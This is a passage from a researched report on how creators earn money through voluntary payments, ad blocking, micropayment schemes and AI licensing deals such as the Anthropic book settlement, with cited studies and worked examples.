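In October 2007 the band Radiohead released its album *In Rainbows* as a download on its own website and let fans decide what to pay. Comscore's *For Radiohead Fans, Does “Free” + “Download” = “Freeload”?* (2007) used a panel of people who had agreed to let the company monitor their browsing. It estimated that 38% of downloaders paid something in the first 29 days. Those who paid gave $6.00 on average, and the average across all downloaders was $2.26.

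| Price paid | Share of downloaders | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 0% |
| Up to $4 | 17% | 8% |
| $4.01 to $8 | 6% | 12% |
| $8.01 to $12 | 12% | 52% |
| $12.01 to $20 | 4% | 27% |

About one in six downloaders paid more than $8, which was roughly what an album cost on iTunes, or more. Together, these fans provided nearly four-fifths of the band's income from the downloads.

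*MIT Technology Review* reported that the band's representatives called Comscore's figures "wholly inaccurate", and that Comscore had recently undercounted visits to another website by about 60%. The band never disclosed the average price. If Comscore was right, and all 1.2 million visitors to the site downloaded the album, the download brought in at most $2.7 million that month. *Billboard* guessed that an ordinary CD release would have earned the band between $2 million and $3 million.

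A year later, the band's publisher, Warner Chappell, revealed that the download had earned Radiohead more before the CD came out than its previous album had earned in total. Radiohead had released the previous album through a record label, which took a share of the income. This time the band had no label to pay, so it could have earned more from *In Rainbows* even if fans had spent less.

Free copies did not stop people from buying the album. According to Exclaim!, it sold three million copies across all formats, including 1.75 million CDs and about 100,000 box sets. Stereogum reports that more people downloaded it through the file-sharing system BitTorrent than from the band's site. The official download could also be free, but people who used BitTorrent never saw the request for money.

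### Humble Bundle

Humble Bundle began in 2010 by selling a package of independent computer games at whatever price the buyer chose. Buyers also decided how to divide their payment between the developers and two charities. The first bundle raised $1,273,588 in two weeks, according to Techdirt's *Some Final Stats On The Humble Indie Bundle* (2010). Each developer received $166,726, and each charity a little more. The games were not new and might otherwise have sold few more copies, so most of the developers' share was probably extra income. Licensing often earns substantial money from old work, but this is one of the few examples of voluntary payment doing so.

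Later bundles withheld games from people who paid little. Agarwal's *Humble Bundle* (2013) explains that buyers in 2013 had to pay at least about $1 to get anything, and that those who beat the average, then $4.80, got two more games. VideoGamer's *Humble Indie Bundle V closes at over 5 million* reports that the fifth independent games bundle, which also reserved some games for people who paid above the average, sold 598,963 copies at an average of $8.53. That average reflects both generosity and the price of four more games.

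The same approach has worked for books. Humble's e-book bundles took in $21.3 million in 2018, according to Publishers Weekly's *Humble Bundle Books Gets a Bump It Can Brag About* (2019). But an author can't simply copy it, because Humble already had a very large audience of game players when it added books, and it chose which publishers to include.

### Tips to street performers

Street performers are a better comparison for an unknown creator, since much of their audience has never heard of them. In *When Weather Dampens Generosity*, Elkins and Fry describe 82 performers who took tips by phone through QR codes at the 2022 Edinburgh Fringe, a three-week arts festival. Over 1,587 shows, they received just over 2,000 digital tips worth £12,004. That is just under £6 per tip, but only about £7.60 per show, or £146 per performer. They also passed a hat for cash, so their full earnings were higher.

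To tip, spectators had to get out a phone, scan the code, open a page and complete the payment, and many gave up before finishing. They scanned the codes nearly 5,000 times, but more than half of the scans did not lead to a tip. Scans fell from about three per show in dry weather to less than one with 3 mm of rain, although earlier research on street performers had found that bad weather increased donations. Performers drew lots each morning to decide who could choose a time and place first, so the best-known acts did not automatically get the dry afternoons.

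Online tips to street performers depend more on reputation. Elkins and Fry also studied gifts to 3,757 performers in 121 countries through a website where performers have profiles and visitors can become fans. According to CultureCase's (2025) summary, performers with more fans and fuller profiles were more likely to receive a donation and received larger ones. A juggler can draw an audience on the street by juggling, but online she first needs people to find her page.

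### Wikipedia and other large institutions

Free work can raise a lot of money when an enormous number of people use it. Wikipedia appears to bring in roughly $200 million a year in donations. That figure is inferred from an estimate in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, that processing donations costs the Wikimedia Foundation more than $8 million a year, or about 3.9% of the money people give.

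Asking for donations takes substantial work. Wikimedia runs hundreds of tests a year, each comparing different banners on live pages for about an hour, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Wikimedia Lets Donor Research Guide Its Online Fundraising*. In 2009, a banner linking to a personal letter from Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, did 20 times better than the next best message. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) spends 11% of its budget on donor support and can answer donors in 25 languages. A writer with 5,000 readers could also write a personal letter, but she has too few donors to test reliably which of two letters works better.

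American public radio stations interrupt their programmes to ask for pledges, and the *Guardian* asks its non-paying readers to contribute. Like Wikipedia, they have large audiences, familiar names and fundraising staff.

Smaller institutions can raise useful sums too. World History Encyclopedia's *Your Impact in Action (April–June 2026)* (2026) reports that an appeal for server costs raised $16,265 from 380 donors, an average of $43. More than half of them had never given before. This would be several months' income for a single writer, but people may give more readily to a non-profit with a library of reference articles than to a writer who needs to pay rent.

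### What makes people give more

Suggesting a higher amount is the simplest way to raise payments. In Edinburgh, Elkins and Fry showed people three suggested amounts on the payment page and varied the middle one from £3 to £20. People who saw £20 gave almost £1.20 more on average than those who saw £3. The average tip was about £6. Elkins and Fry recommend suggesting £10 to £15, because a higher amount risks putting people off.

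Showing that other people pay also helps. Jöntgen, Lingnau and colleagues (2024), in *This is why we pay*, combined Patreon pledges from 2013 to 2015 with an experiment in which 303 people chose between fictional creators. People were willing to pay more to creators who already had many supporters, as one would expect if many people give only when others do. Greiff and Egbert describe a survey in which readers of a free online newsletter said they would give more if they expected others to.

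People also seem to respond to need. The supporters in Jöntgen and colleagues' study were willing to pay less to a creator whose monthly income was high. But hiding the figure also lowered their willingness to pay, so a successful creator can't easily avoid the problem. Online donations to street performers rose during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Beyond the Realm of Cash*. This could reflect sympathy for people who had lost their work, but audiences also had fewer chances to give cash in person.

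A large donor can offer matching funds, such as $1 for every $1 that others give. This doubles the effect of each gift, but if donors are as insensitive to amounts as the customers in *Signaling Virtue*, a more generous match may achieve little more than a small one. The analogy is limited because those customers were buying something and nobody matched their payments. An unknown creator would also have to find someone willing to fund the match.

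Public recognition can backfire. At the Vienna restaurant, customers paid €4.66 when they handed the money directly to the staff and €0.71 more when they put it in an envelope, though the difference disappeared when they knew what other people had paid. When Magnatune let artists know who had bought their music and for how much, the average payment barely changed, at $8.05 instead of $7.99, but the number of buyers per day fell by 20% and revenue by 25%. *Study: Guilt Tipping Changes Consumer Behavior* (2024) found a similar trade-off among 36,888 customers, who tipped more when they felt observed but were more likely to return when they could tip in private.

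For a creator who relies on the same people to give every month, keeping them matters more than getting a slightly larger first gift. She could publicly thank only the supporters who want others to know they gave.

Optional extra payments can also work on top of a fixed price. Vimeo, which helps film-makers sell their work online, tested a feature that let customers pay more than the asking price. Across 13 titles, 34% of full-price buyers did so. The average extra payment was 75% of the price, mainly because a few people gave a lot. If that average covers only those who paid extra, 100 buyers of a $10 film would add about $255 to the required $1,000. The sample is small, and Vimeo was promoting its own product. Still, people who have already decided to buy are probably easier to persuade to pay extra than people who are watching for free.

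### Whether people keep giving

Individual customers tend to pay less as they get used to choosing the price. Greiff and Egbert found two field experiments that followed repeat purchases. Payments fell over eight weeks in one and between the first and second purchases in the other. Average payments at the Vienna restaurant also declined but levelled off at about €5 after two years. The restaurant attracted enough new customers to increase its revenue slightly.

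A creator could do the same only if her audience kept growing. The restaurant also had a lasting relationship with its customers, 81% of whom ate there at least once a month. Greiff and Egbert suggest that regulars pay partly to keep a place open when nothing else can replace it. They present this as a hypothesis. If they are right, AI could weaken support for creators whose work is easy to imitate, but devoted fans of a particular writer would still have a reason to pay.

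Talking to one another may help supporters keep voluntary payment going. In a laboratory game that Greiff and Egbert describe, eight buyers repeatedly chose what to pay a seller. The seller would return to fixed prices if takings fell below a known threshold. The game lasted about 190 rounds on average. Voluntary pricing lasted 10 or 11 rounds when buyers could not communicate, 36 when they could suggest payments and 168 when they could chat. Some creators already run chat groups for their members, but agreeing on a fair price is much harder for 800 people than for eight.

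### What an unknown creator could expect

If a musician with 10,000 followers released an album on Radiohead's terms and one follower in ten downloaded it, she would earn $2,260 before fees, assuming they paid at the rate Comscore estimated for Radiohead's fans. To replace $5,000 a year in lost licence income, she would need about 2,200 downloads a year, and probably a new album each year. Most musicians in de Rijk and Prey's survey had fewer than 10,000 followers.

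Radiohead's average may also be too high an estimate for her. Michael Laskow, who ran a company that helped musicians find deals, pointed out in Comscore's report that a record label had spent 15 years helping the band build its audience. A new band would have to attract listeners on its own before it could ask them for money.

An unknown creator has the advantage that she can know many of her supporters personally. Survey experiments in Greiff and Egbert's review found that people pay less when they are anonymous or feel distant from the seller. A local musician may therefore collect more from each listener than a distant star would. But closeness can't make up for a very small audience. Even if all 100 of a musician's regular listeners gave $20 a year, she would collect only $2,000.

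### Donations and concern about AI

These cases provide no evidence that concern about AI has increased donations. Most of the trials took place before generative AI was common, and none tested whether mentioning AI made people give more.

In *Knowledge is human*, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that supports Wikipedia, contrasts the encyclopedia with AI systems that often fail to separate fact from fake. The piece doesn't report whether this message brought in any money. Wikimedia already tests hundreds of fundraising banners a year, so it could easily compare one that mentions AI with one that doesn't.

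AI may be reducing the number of people who see such requests. Wikimedia found that human page views fell by about 8% over several months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and attributed the decline to generative AI and social media (FlowingData, 2025). Search engines often answer questions with Wikipedia's information, and people who get their answers there don't see the donation banner, just as they don't see newsletters' sign-up forms. Donations could fall by less than 8% if the people who stopped visiting were mostly casual readers who had never given.

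Even if an appeal against AI raised millions for Wikipedia, the money would not directly replace any writer's licence fees. Volunteers write the articles, and donations pay for the staff, technology and legal work that support them.

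## Ad blocking and opt-in support

Creators who don't want to ask for donations can show advertisements instead, which take the audience's attention rather than its money. About a billion people block them. Ad blocking is the best-studied case of consumers withdrawing from a system that pays creators, and it has gone on long enough for researchers to measure its effect on websites. Several companies have also tried to get people who block advertisements to contribute in some other way.

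### How a blocker works and earns money

An ad blocker is usually a free browser extension. When someone opens an article, her browser normally fetches the text from the publisher and the ads from other companies' servers. The blocker stops requests to known advertising addresses and hides any gaps left on the page. The publisher earns nothing from the blocked ads.

Since users pay nothing for the blocker, some blocker companies charge publishers instead. They let certain ads through the filter, often for a fee, a practice called whitelisting. Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, lets "acceptable" ads through by default. In 2015 these were text ads with no animation, placed outside the flow of the article, according to Digitopoly's *How sure are we that Ad-blocking software will ruin the free Internet?* (2015).

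Suppose a news site has a million page views a month and earns $10 per thousand, or $10,000. If readers block the ads on 30% of those views, it earns $7,000. The blocker company then offers to allow text ads on the blocked views, worth $4 per thousand, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. If the site accepts, the blocker company earns $300 and the site earns an extra $900, but the site still earns $2,100 less than it did before anyone installed the blocker.

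eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, reports in its *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) that by 2025 more than 400 million people used blockers that include this kind of filter, and about 96% of them left acceptable ads switched on. Many may never have changed the default, but the figure suggests that most users can tolerate some advertising.

### What blocking did to websites

The main evidence on how ad blocking affects free work is *The effect of ad blocking on website traffic and quality* (Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan, 2018), which studied 2,574 websites between April 2013 and June 2016. It found that each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked ads reduced a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months.

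PageFair's *The Hidden Cost of Adblock* (2017) describes a small or medium-sized site where the share of visitors blocking ads grows steadily from zero to 25% over three years. Traffic first rises by about 5% because the site is more pleasant without ads. It starts to fall after about a year and a half and ends 16% below its starting level.

The site loses advertising income because it has fewer visitors and because a quarter of those who remain don't see the ads. If it began with 100,000 visits a month, it now has 84,000, and only 63,000 of those bring in advertising income, a fall of 37%. Without the drop in visits, the fall would have been 25%.

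Shiller and his co-authors tested whether sites with many ad-blocking visitors would have declined anyway, and still found a decline linked to blocking. They checked whether the sites that later had a lot of blocking were already in decline before 2013, when few people used blockers. They also used an instrumental variable, which limits the comparison to differences in blocking caused by something that had no other reason to affect traffic.

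The sites with more ad blocking also published less over time, which supports the explanation that they lost visitors because they could no longer afford to produce as much content. The most popular fifth of sites showed no loss of traffic. PageFair attributes this to large sites earning most of their money from a small part of their ad space, which they sell directly to advertisers at high prices and can fill as long as enough visitors don't block ads. Small sites sell all their ad space through advertising networks.

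The findings warrant caution for two reasons. Ryan worked for PageFair, which supplied the data and promoted technology for showing ads that blockers can't remove. The study also inferred traffic from Alexa's website ranking, which compares sites with one another. A site falls in the ranking if its readers move to a rival, so the result doesn't show that people read less on the web overall or that creators in general made less.

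Readers respond well to pages without ads. Yan, Miller and Skiera (2021), in *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?*, followed 79,856 registered users of a large European news site for sixteen weeks in 2015. They compared 6,366 people who started using an ad blocker with similar people who did not. The adopters read 21.5% to 43.3% more articles, mainly because they came back more often.

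Someone who becomes more interested in the news might both read more and tire of the ads, so Yan and colleagues also compared early adopters of a blocker with people who adopted one two weeks later. They still found an increase in reading, which fits the early rise in traffic that PageFair describes. Sixteen weeks is too short for any cut in the newsroom's budget to show. The readers who no longer earned the site any advertising money were also becoming its keenest, which should make them good candidates for a subscription.

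### How common blocking is now

These studies describe the web of about ten years ago, when most research on blocking concerned desktop computers. According to eyeo, an estimated 1.1 billion people, or about 30% of internet users, were using ad blockers by the end of 2025. More of them did so on phones (629 million) than on desktops (448 million). The rate was 33% in the United States, 27% in the United Kingdom, 15% in Japan and 41% in Indonesia. The company has an interest in making blocking look important, and its report describes the source of the country rates in two different ways, so small differences between countries mean little.

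The number of people using ad blockers rose by 13% in about two years, but all of the growth came from low- and middle-income countries, where people want to save on mobile data. In richer countries the number fell by 14%. Advertisers generally pay more to reach people in rich countries, so creators' losses from ad blocking have probably grown more slowly than the number of users.

Some blockers have also become stricter. Press Gazette reports an estimate that 976 million people use software that blocks ads, including whitelisted ones, as well as the site's visitor statistics and any message asking people to pay. These visits make up 18% of web traffic. Only a minority of these people actively chose to block ads, according to Storyboard18's *Dark traffic to hit 1.1 billion users in 2026 significantly affecting advertisers*, which summarises an analysis by the marketing research firm WARC.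 Because these visitors never see pop-up messages, a creator can't use one to turn them into supporters.

### When readers gain and when they lose

Readers who block ads avoid an annoyance now but may get worse articles later. Gritckevich, Katona and Sarvary, in *Ad Blocking*, built a mathematical model to find out which effect is larger. It has three kinds of players: a publisher, a company that makes an ad blocker, and readers who differ in how much they dislike ads. Columbia Business School's *Online Content and the Ad Blocking Problem* explains the reasoning:

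1. The publisher decides how much to spend on content and how many ads to show.
2. The blocker company threatens to remove all the ads, then offers to let some through for a fee.
3. The publisher pays, because some advertising income is better than none.
4. Readers install the blocker because they will see fewer ads.
5. The publisher, knowing that it will have to share its income, spends less on content in the first place.

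An example with invented numbers shows how ad blocking can help some readers and hurt others. Suppose an article is worth 10 points to any reader. Annoyance from its ads takes away 4 points for a typical reader, leaving her with 6. It would take away 12 for a reader who hates ads, so he stays away and gets nothing. A blocker then removes three-quarters of the annoyance for each reader, but the publisher's budget shrinks and the article is worth only 6 points. After subtracting the remaining annoyance, the typical reader gets 5 points, one fewer than before, and the reader who hates ads gets 3 instead of nothing.

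In this example, all readers would gain if quality fell by less than 3 points, so the outcome depends on how sharply the publisher cuts its spending. Gritckevich and his co-authors found that under a broad range of conditions, readers as a group end up worse off because the loss of quality outweighs the average reader's gain from blocking ads. They attribute this to blocker companies charging publishers rather than the readers who benefit, so every dollar a blocker earns reduces what publishers can spend on content.

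In the model, the ad-blocking company does better when it has less than complete bargaining power, because publishers then trust it to take less. If they expected to lose all the income from readers who block ads, they would invest so little that hardly any advertising money would be left to share.

Despotakis, Ravi and Srinivasan present a rival model, more favourable to ad blockers, in *The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers*, which Carnegie Mellon University summarises. They argue that a site whose users are very sensitive to ads can't earn much from advertising to them even if it forbids blockers, so letting them block can leave both the site and its users better off. The two models differ mainly in how much the site would have earned from the people who block. The decline that Shiller and his co-authors measured suggests that the lost income mattered, at least for small and medium-sized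 sites.

### What blocking does to purchases

Ad blocking could cost creators less than it seems if people who hate ads never buy anything from ads. *The Impact of Ad-blockers on Online Consumer Behavior* (Todri, 2021) tested this with the browsing and shopping records of 92,529 Americans from 2015 to 2018, about a tenth of whom installed a blocker. It used difference-in-differences to compare the spending of people who installed one with that of people who had not.

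Online spending fell by 1.45%, or about 56 cents a week for the average person in the data, who spent $38.56. Todri also estimates a total drop of $14.2 billion a year, but that figure is much less reliable than the percentage because she applied her estimate to 615 million blocker users, many of them outside the United States.

The fall in spending was concentrated among brands the person had never bought before, and part of the money moved to brands they already knew. People who used blockers also visited search engines and shops less often, so they did not make up for the missing ads by looking for new products themselves.

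Todri's data cover online shopping in general, but the same pattern would hurt unknown creators. A new novelist can't advertise her book to readers who block ads, while a famous novelist doesn't need the ad. Fan payments also favour creators who already have an audience, so a newcomer who loses readers to ad blocking is unlikely to make up the difference with memberships.

### Whether people who block will pay

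People who block ads may be good customers. Digiday reports that *The Atlantic* found they viewed many more pages than its average visitor. According to eyeo, 73% of them said they would be at least somewhat likely to create an account to read articles, compared with 62% of other people. However, creating an account is usually free, so this is weak evidence about whether they would pay.

Many people pay to get rid of ads. In experiments on the music service Pandora, listeners who heard more ads used the service less, but more of them bought subscriptions, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). Pandora could sell ad-free listening because listeners couldn't easily get it any other way. The main difficulty in selling ad-free reading to people who use ad blockers is that they already get it for free.

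Publishers can try to change this by denying access to visitors who use ad blockers. *To be Tough or Soft* (Zhao, Kalra and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment at Forbes, where Kalra worked, with 40,000 visitors who used blockers. At first, all of them saw acceptable ads. From September 13, 2018, half instead saw a wall telling them to turn off the blocker for the page or the site, or leave.

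The wall reduced pages viewed per visit by 19.3% and time spent by 23%. Nearly all of the decline came from people with little attachment to the site. The most frequent readers viewed about as much as before, so most of them must have allowed the ads. Over the following weeks fewer people came back, but those who did were increasingly willing to turn off their ad blockers.

A publisher might still earn more with the wall, because everyone who gets past it sees ordinary ads. If the wall turns 100 page views with acceptable ads into about 81 with ordinary ads, it raises revenue in the short run when each view with ordinary ads earns at least 24% more. But this calculation leaves out the readers who never return, some of whom might have become loyal later.

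The wall at Forbes did not offer the option to pay, but in June 2017 Google began testing a tool that did. Funding Choices lets publishers ask visitors with ad blockers either to allow ads or to buy a pass that removes them (Google's *Building a better web for everyone*). By April 2018, an average of 16% of these visitors were allowing ads, and up to 37% did so on some sites, according to Google's *Helping publishers recover lost revenue from ad blocking* (2018). In one month 4.5 million people agreed, producing 90 million extra page views with ads. At $5 per thousand views, all the publishers together would earn $450,000, or 10 cents per person who agreed.

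Digiday's *Google expands its tool for publishers to combat ad blocking* reports that 22% of visitors with ad blockers allowed ads on sites that put up a wall, compared with 15% on sites that only asked. Publishers chose their own approach, so the sites may have differed in other ways. A site that only asks also keeps the other 85% of these readers, who may share its articles or subscribe later.

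Google reported how many people allowed ads but not how many bought a pass. The product chief of New York Media, which tried the tool on its food site Grub Street, told Digiday that he did not "see a lot of people paying for an ad-free experience". So when readers could allow ads, pay or leave, a minority allowed ads and very few seem to have paid.

European websites now offer a similar choice about privacy. *Paying for Privacy* (2024) describes "pay-or-tracking walls", on which a visitor must pay, accept tracking, or leave. Some paid versions also have fewer ads. In focus groups for *I will never pay for this* (2025), participants in every group said they would never pay, and some said they would accept the tracking. Others would pay for something exclusive. Focus groups can't show how common each view is, but these answers suggest that the absence of tracking or ads is hard to sell by itself.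 Exclusive work, which Patreon and Substack already sell, is probably easier to sell.

### Schemes that tried to replace the ads

A reader who blocks ads visits dozens of sites a month and would owe each very little. Card fees make such small payments impractical. *The Nuts and Bolts of Micropayments* (2017) describes Blendle, a service that sold single newspaper articles for about 20 cents. With a card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, processing a separate payment for each article would cost more than the article. Most schemes therefore collect one larger sum from each reader and divide it among the sites.

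| Scheme | What the user puts in | Who gets the money | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattr | A monthly sum | Creators whose pages the user marks with a click | 10% |
| Google Contributor, second version | The price of a pass | The site the pass is for | 10% |
| Scroll | $4.99 a month | Partner sites, by time spent | About 30% |
| Brave | Attention to Brave's own ads | The user, who may pass it on to creators | 30% |

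Flattr, which came first, said around 2012 that its 10% fee "might sound a lot" but did not cover its running costs. Even 100,000 people giving $5 a month would have produced only $50,000 a month in fees. Flattr was replying to a user's complaint on the blog This Time Self-Hosted, and it asked the same blogger how it could attract more users. Readers have little reason to join such a scheme until many of their favourite creators have, and creators have little reason to join until many readers have.

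Recurring donations can raise very little. Gratipay, a service for such donations, moved $1.1 million in five and a half years, mostly from companies to open-source software projects, according to Changelog's *The End of Gratipay*. That is about $200,000 a year, roughly what Patreon now pays out every hour, and it was shared among hundreds of projects.

Google already had plenty of users and publishers. The first version of its Contributor service let people pay fractions of a cent to remove ads that Google would otherwise have shown them. Android Central's *Google Contributor as we know it is being unceremoniously shut down* reports that Google closed this version in January 2017. Google replaced it with the passes that Grub Street's readers mostly declined. Each pass removed ads from only one site, while a free blocker removed them from nearly all sites.

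Scroll had the clearest plan for paying publishers more than advertising did. It started with figures for a group of American publishers that earned $7 billion a year in digital advertising from 234 million visitors, or about $2.50 a month per visitor. According to Nieman Lab's *Hunting for reader revenue, Scroll sets up shop for 2019* (2018), Scroll would charge $5 a month and pass on $3.50 to publishers, 40% more than they earned from advertising.

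This comparison is too favourable, because the $2.50 is an average over everyone who visited the publishers' sites, including people who read only one article. People who pay to remove ads from news sites probably read a lot of news. If a Scroll subscriber read twice as much as the average visitor, ads might have earned $5 a month from her, and the publishers would lose $1.50 a month when she joined. They would gain the full $3.50 only if she had been blocking ads before. So Scroll needed to attract people who already blocked ads for free and therefore had the least reason to pay.

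The payments would also have been tiny for a small site. If a subscriber spent 2% of her reading time on one writer's site, the writer would get 7 cents a month. To replace $5,000 a year in lost licence income, he would need about 6,000 such subscribers.

Scroll launched in January 2020 and signed up hundreds of sites, including *The Atlantic* and *USA Today*. The largest American news brands stayed out, and one publishing source thought the sums were too small to be worth the trouble, according to Turvill (2021), in *Why ad-blocking subscription service Scroll is a must-watch platform for publishers*. The news site Insider found that some readers were paying for both its own subscription and Scroll, and began to sell the two together. Insider's chief operating officer said the economics worked, though he gave no figures.

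Twitter bought Scroll in May 2021 and stopped new sign-ups. Fortune (2021) reported that Twitter hoped to let people read newsletters and articles from certain publishers without ads. Twitter then made ad-free articles one feature of a $2.99 subscription and shared some of the revenue with publishers, according to Nieman Lab's *Articles tagged Scroll*. Even if it had shared 70% of that price, publishers would have received $2.09 a month per subscriber, less than the $2.50 that ads earned from an average visitor. Twitter dropped the feature after Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. Two changes of owner ended the experiment before it had grown large, so Scroll's closure doesn't prove that readers rejected it.

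Brave has lasted longest, perhaps because it doesn't ask users for money. It is a free browser that blocks ads on websites and offers to show its own ads instead. Users who accept receive 70% of the revenue in a digital currency called the Basic Attention Token, according to Brave's *Transparency Data Feed*. They can keep the tokens or give them to registered creators. In 2017, Brave by default divided a user's contributions among registered sites and channels based on the time spent on each, as TechCrunch's *Blockchain browser Brave makes push to reward content makers and YouTubers* (2017) describes.

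This arrangement puts the creator in a weak position. Suppose Brave removes the ads from a blogger's page and earns $1 by showing its own. The reader gets 70 cents and Brave keeps 30. The blogger, who used to receive ad income automatically, now gets nothing unless the reader decides to donate some of their share.

Brave funded much of the early giving itself. It reported giving users a million dollars' worth of tokens to pass on to creators. This shows that people will give away money they have just received for that purpose, but not that they will spend their own. Registered creators could also earn about $5 in tokens for each new user they brought to the browser. Brave paid these fees for advertising from a pool of some 300 million tokens reserved for promotion, so they were not support from readers.

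In July 2026, Brave's *BAT Roadmap 4.0* reported more than 120 million browser users and over 2 million registered websites and creators. It did not give the total creators had received, and the number registered does not show how much they earned. Brave also plans to phase out pop-up notifications, one of its main kinds of ad, and tie rewards more closely to payment card purchases. Users would then earn tokens for buying things as well as for viewing ads, but creators would still depend on users choosing to donate.

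Ad-free memberships sold by a single publisher avoid some of these problems. The publisher doesn't have to persuade rivals to join, keeps a larger share of the revenue, and can include exclusive articles. Sarvary told Columbia Business School that people who are sensitive to ads tend to be less sensitive to price, which makes them good customers for these memberships. He thought that well-known publications with affluent readers, such as *The New York Times* and *The Economist*, were best placed to sell them. Bloggers can't sell much to readers who visit only once a month through a search engine.

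### From blocking ads to refusing AI work

Ad blocking takes money from the people who make web pages, and Shiller and his co-authors found that it damaged small websites. Refusing to buy AI-written books would instead hurt AI sellers, who compete with human authors. The damage might also be milder, because the websites published less when they could no longer pay for writing, whereas AI books cost almost nothing to produce.

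Refusing AI work can help human creators more easily than ad blocking could, because it can leave people with money to spend on human work. A reader who decides against a $6 AI thriller still has the $6, whereas blocking ads saves a reader nothing except mobile data charges, so any payment to a writer has to come out of his other spending. This advantage disappears when the same monthly subscription covers both AI and human songs.

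Motives also differ. Most people block ads because they find them slow, intrusive or bad for privacy, and not paying doesn't show that they are indifferent to writers. The Swedish readers who avoid AI books out of loyalty to authors would probably be more willing to pay. But people who avoid AI pictures because they look ugly are much more like people who block ads, since a filter that removes the pictures gives them what they wanted.

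Ad blocking spread because people could install a blocker once and forget about it. *Out of Site* (2019) describes a browser extension that adapts the same technology to online boycotts. An extension that hid AI work could spread in the same way if it could recognise the work reliably, but that is much harder than recognising the web address an ad loads from. Its owner would also need an income. If the owner copied the ad-blocking companies and charged AI firms to let "acceptable" AI work through, the fees would go to the owner and not to human artists.

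A viewer who skips an AI-made video and watches a human-made one instead normally earns its creator a little advertising money, but if the viewer is one of the 1.1 billion people who block ads, the creator may get nothing.

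## What AI companies pay to license creative work

How much fans would have to pay to replace missing licence fees depends on the size of those fees. AI companies pay for creative work in several ways, and a creator may receive anywhere from about a cent a year for a photograph to a few thousand dollars for a book. Most of the money goes first to companies that own or manage many works, and their contracts with creators determine how much they pass on.

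| Source of the money | Total | What one creator gets | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic book settlement, 2026 | $1.5 billion | About $1,575 per book if a publisher takes half | Once, in two instalments |
| HarperCollins training licence, 2024 | $5,000 per book | $2,500 per book | Once, for three years |
| Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, 2023 | Perhaps $4 million to $5 million per payment | About $15 for a typical portfolio | Every six months |
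| News Corp's deal with Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Undisclosed | Yearly for three years |
| Yahoo's collective licence, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the money goes to publishers | Continuing |

### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest known payment came from a lawsuit that three authors filed in 2024 against Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. A federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Anthropic had obtained millions of books from pirate websites.

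The money compensates for piracy and is not a fee for training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books without permission was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent, provided that the company had acquired the books legally. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains how the payments work:

1. A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, it had a standard book number or Amazon's equivalent, and someone had registered its copyright in the United States in time. That left 482,460 books.
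2. Authors and publishers had until March 30, 2026 to make a claim. They claimed 440,490 books, or 91%.
3. After lawyers' fees and costs, every claimed book gets the same amount. The first instalment, which began to go out in the week of November 23, is $2,203.56, or about 70% of the total. The full amount is therefore about $3,150.
4. If a publisher still holds rights to the book, it takes half by default, except for textbooks and other educational titles, where the contract decides. The author of a novel would get about $1,575, and two co-authors about $790 each. A self-published author keeps everything.

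The publishers' half has angered some authors. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement and expects about $21 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Publishers share in the award because they legally own the exclusive publishing rights that authors sell them.

Every book earns the same amount, so an obscure novelist gets as much per title as a bestselling one. On Patreon, by contrast, a few creators receive most of the money. But authors whose publishers forgot to register the copyright get nothing, however much Anthropic used their books. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this mistake.

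A novelist would keep roughly $4.05 of each $5 monthly payment from a fan, so she would need about 32 paying members to earn $1,575 in a year. With three members, she would need almost eleven years. Finding 32 members is a modest target for a writer with a following, but many of the authors on the list may not have even three readers who would pay them every month.

### Deals with publishers and record labels

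In late 2024, HarperCollins negotiated a licence for an AI company, which news reports identified as Microsoft, to train on some of its older non-fiction books for three years. Authors who agreed would get $2,500 per title, and HarperCollins would keep another $2,500. The author's fee comes to $833 a year, about what 17 members paying $5 a month would bring in.

News publishers have made larger deals, but it is harder to trace the money to individual writers. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years and signed a deal with Condé Nast for an undisclosed amount. News Corp already had an agreement with OpenAI, which *The Wall Street Journal*, a News Corp newspaper, valued in 2024 at more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits for OpenAI's technology. Together, the two deals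 might bring News Corp $100 million a year. That is about 1% of its revenue, which was $2.28 billion in a single quarter of 2026 and includes businesses other than news.

A staff reporter's employer normally owns her articles, so she has no automatic claim to a share of the licensing fees. The money may help pay her salary or save her job, but it could equally go to shareholders. A freelancer's share depends on which rights she sold. The publisher needs her permission if she kept the right to license her articles to AI companies, but she gets nothing more if she sold all her rights for a flat fee.

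AI companies are also changing what they buy from publishers. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a less common part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). AI companies increasingly want current articles that a chatbot can consult when it answers a question. Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reports that Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, has a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. Such deals can provide a continuing income to people who produce fresh information, but they offer little to a novelist whose books have already been used to train a model.

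Record companies have moved from suing AI music services to licensing music to them. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music reached agreements with Udio and Suno the following month. The companies announced plans for licensed services but did not disclose any payment amounts. Warner said its artists and songwriters could decide whether to let the services use their voices and compositions.

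A musician's income from such a deal depends on how the label divides the money and on her contract. In a hypothetical deal that paid a label $1 million for 100,000 recordings, an equal split would give each recording $10, and a singer on a 20% royalty would get $2 per recording. If the label divided the money by popularity, a few stars would receive much more and most musicians would receive less than $2.

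### Funds for photographers and illustrators

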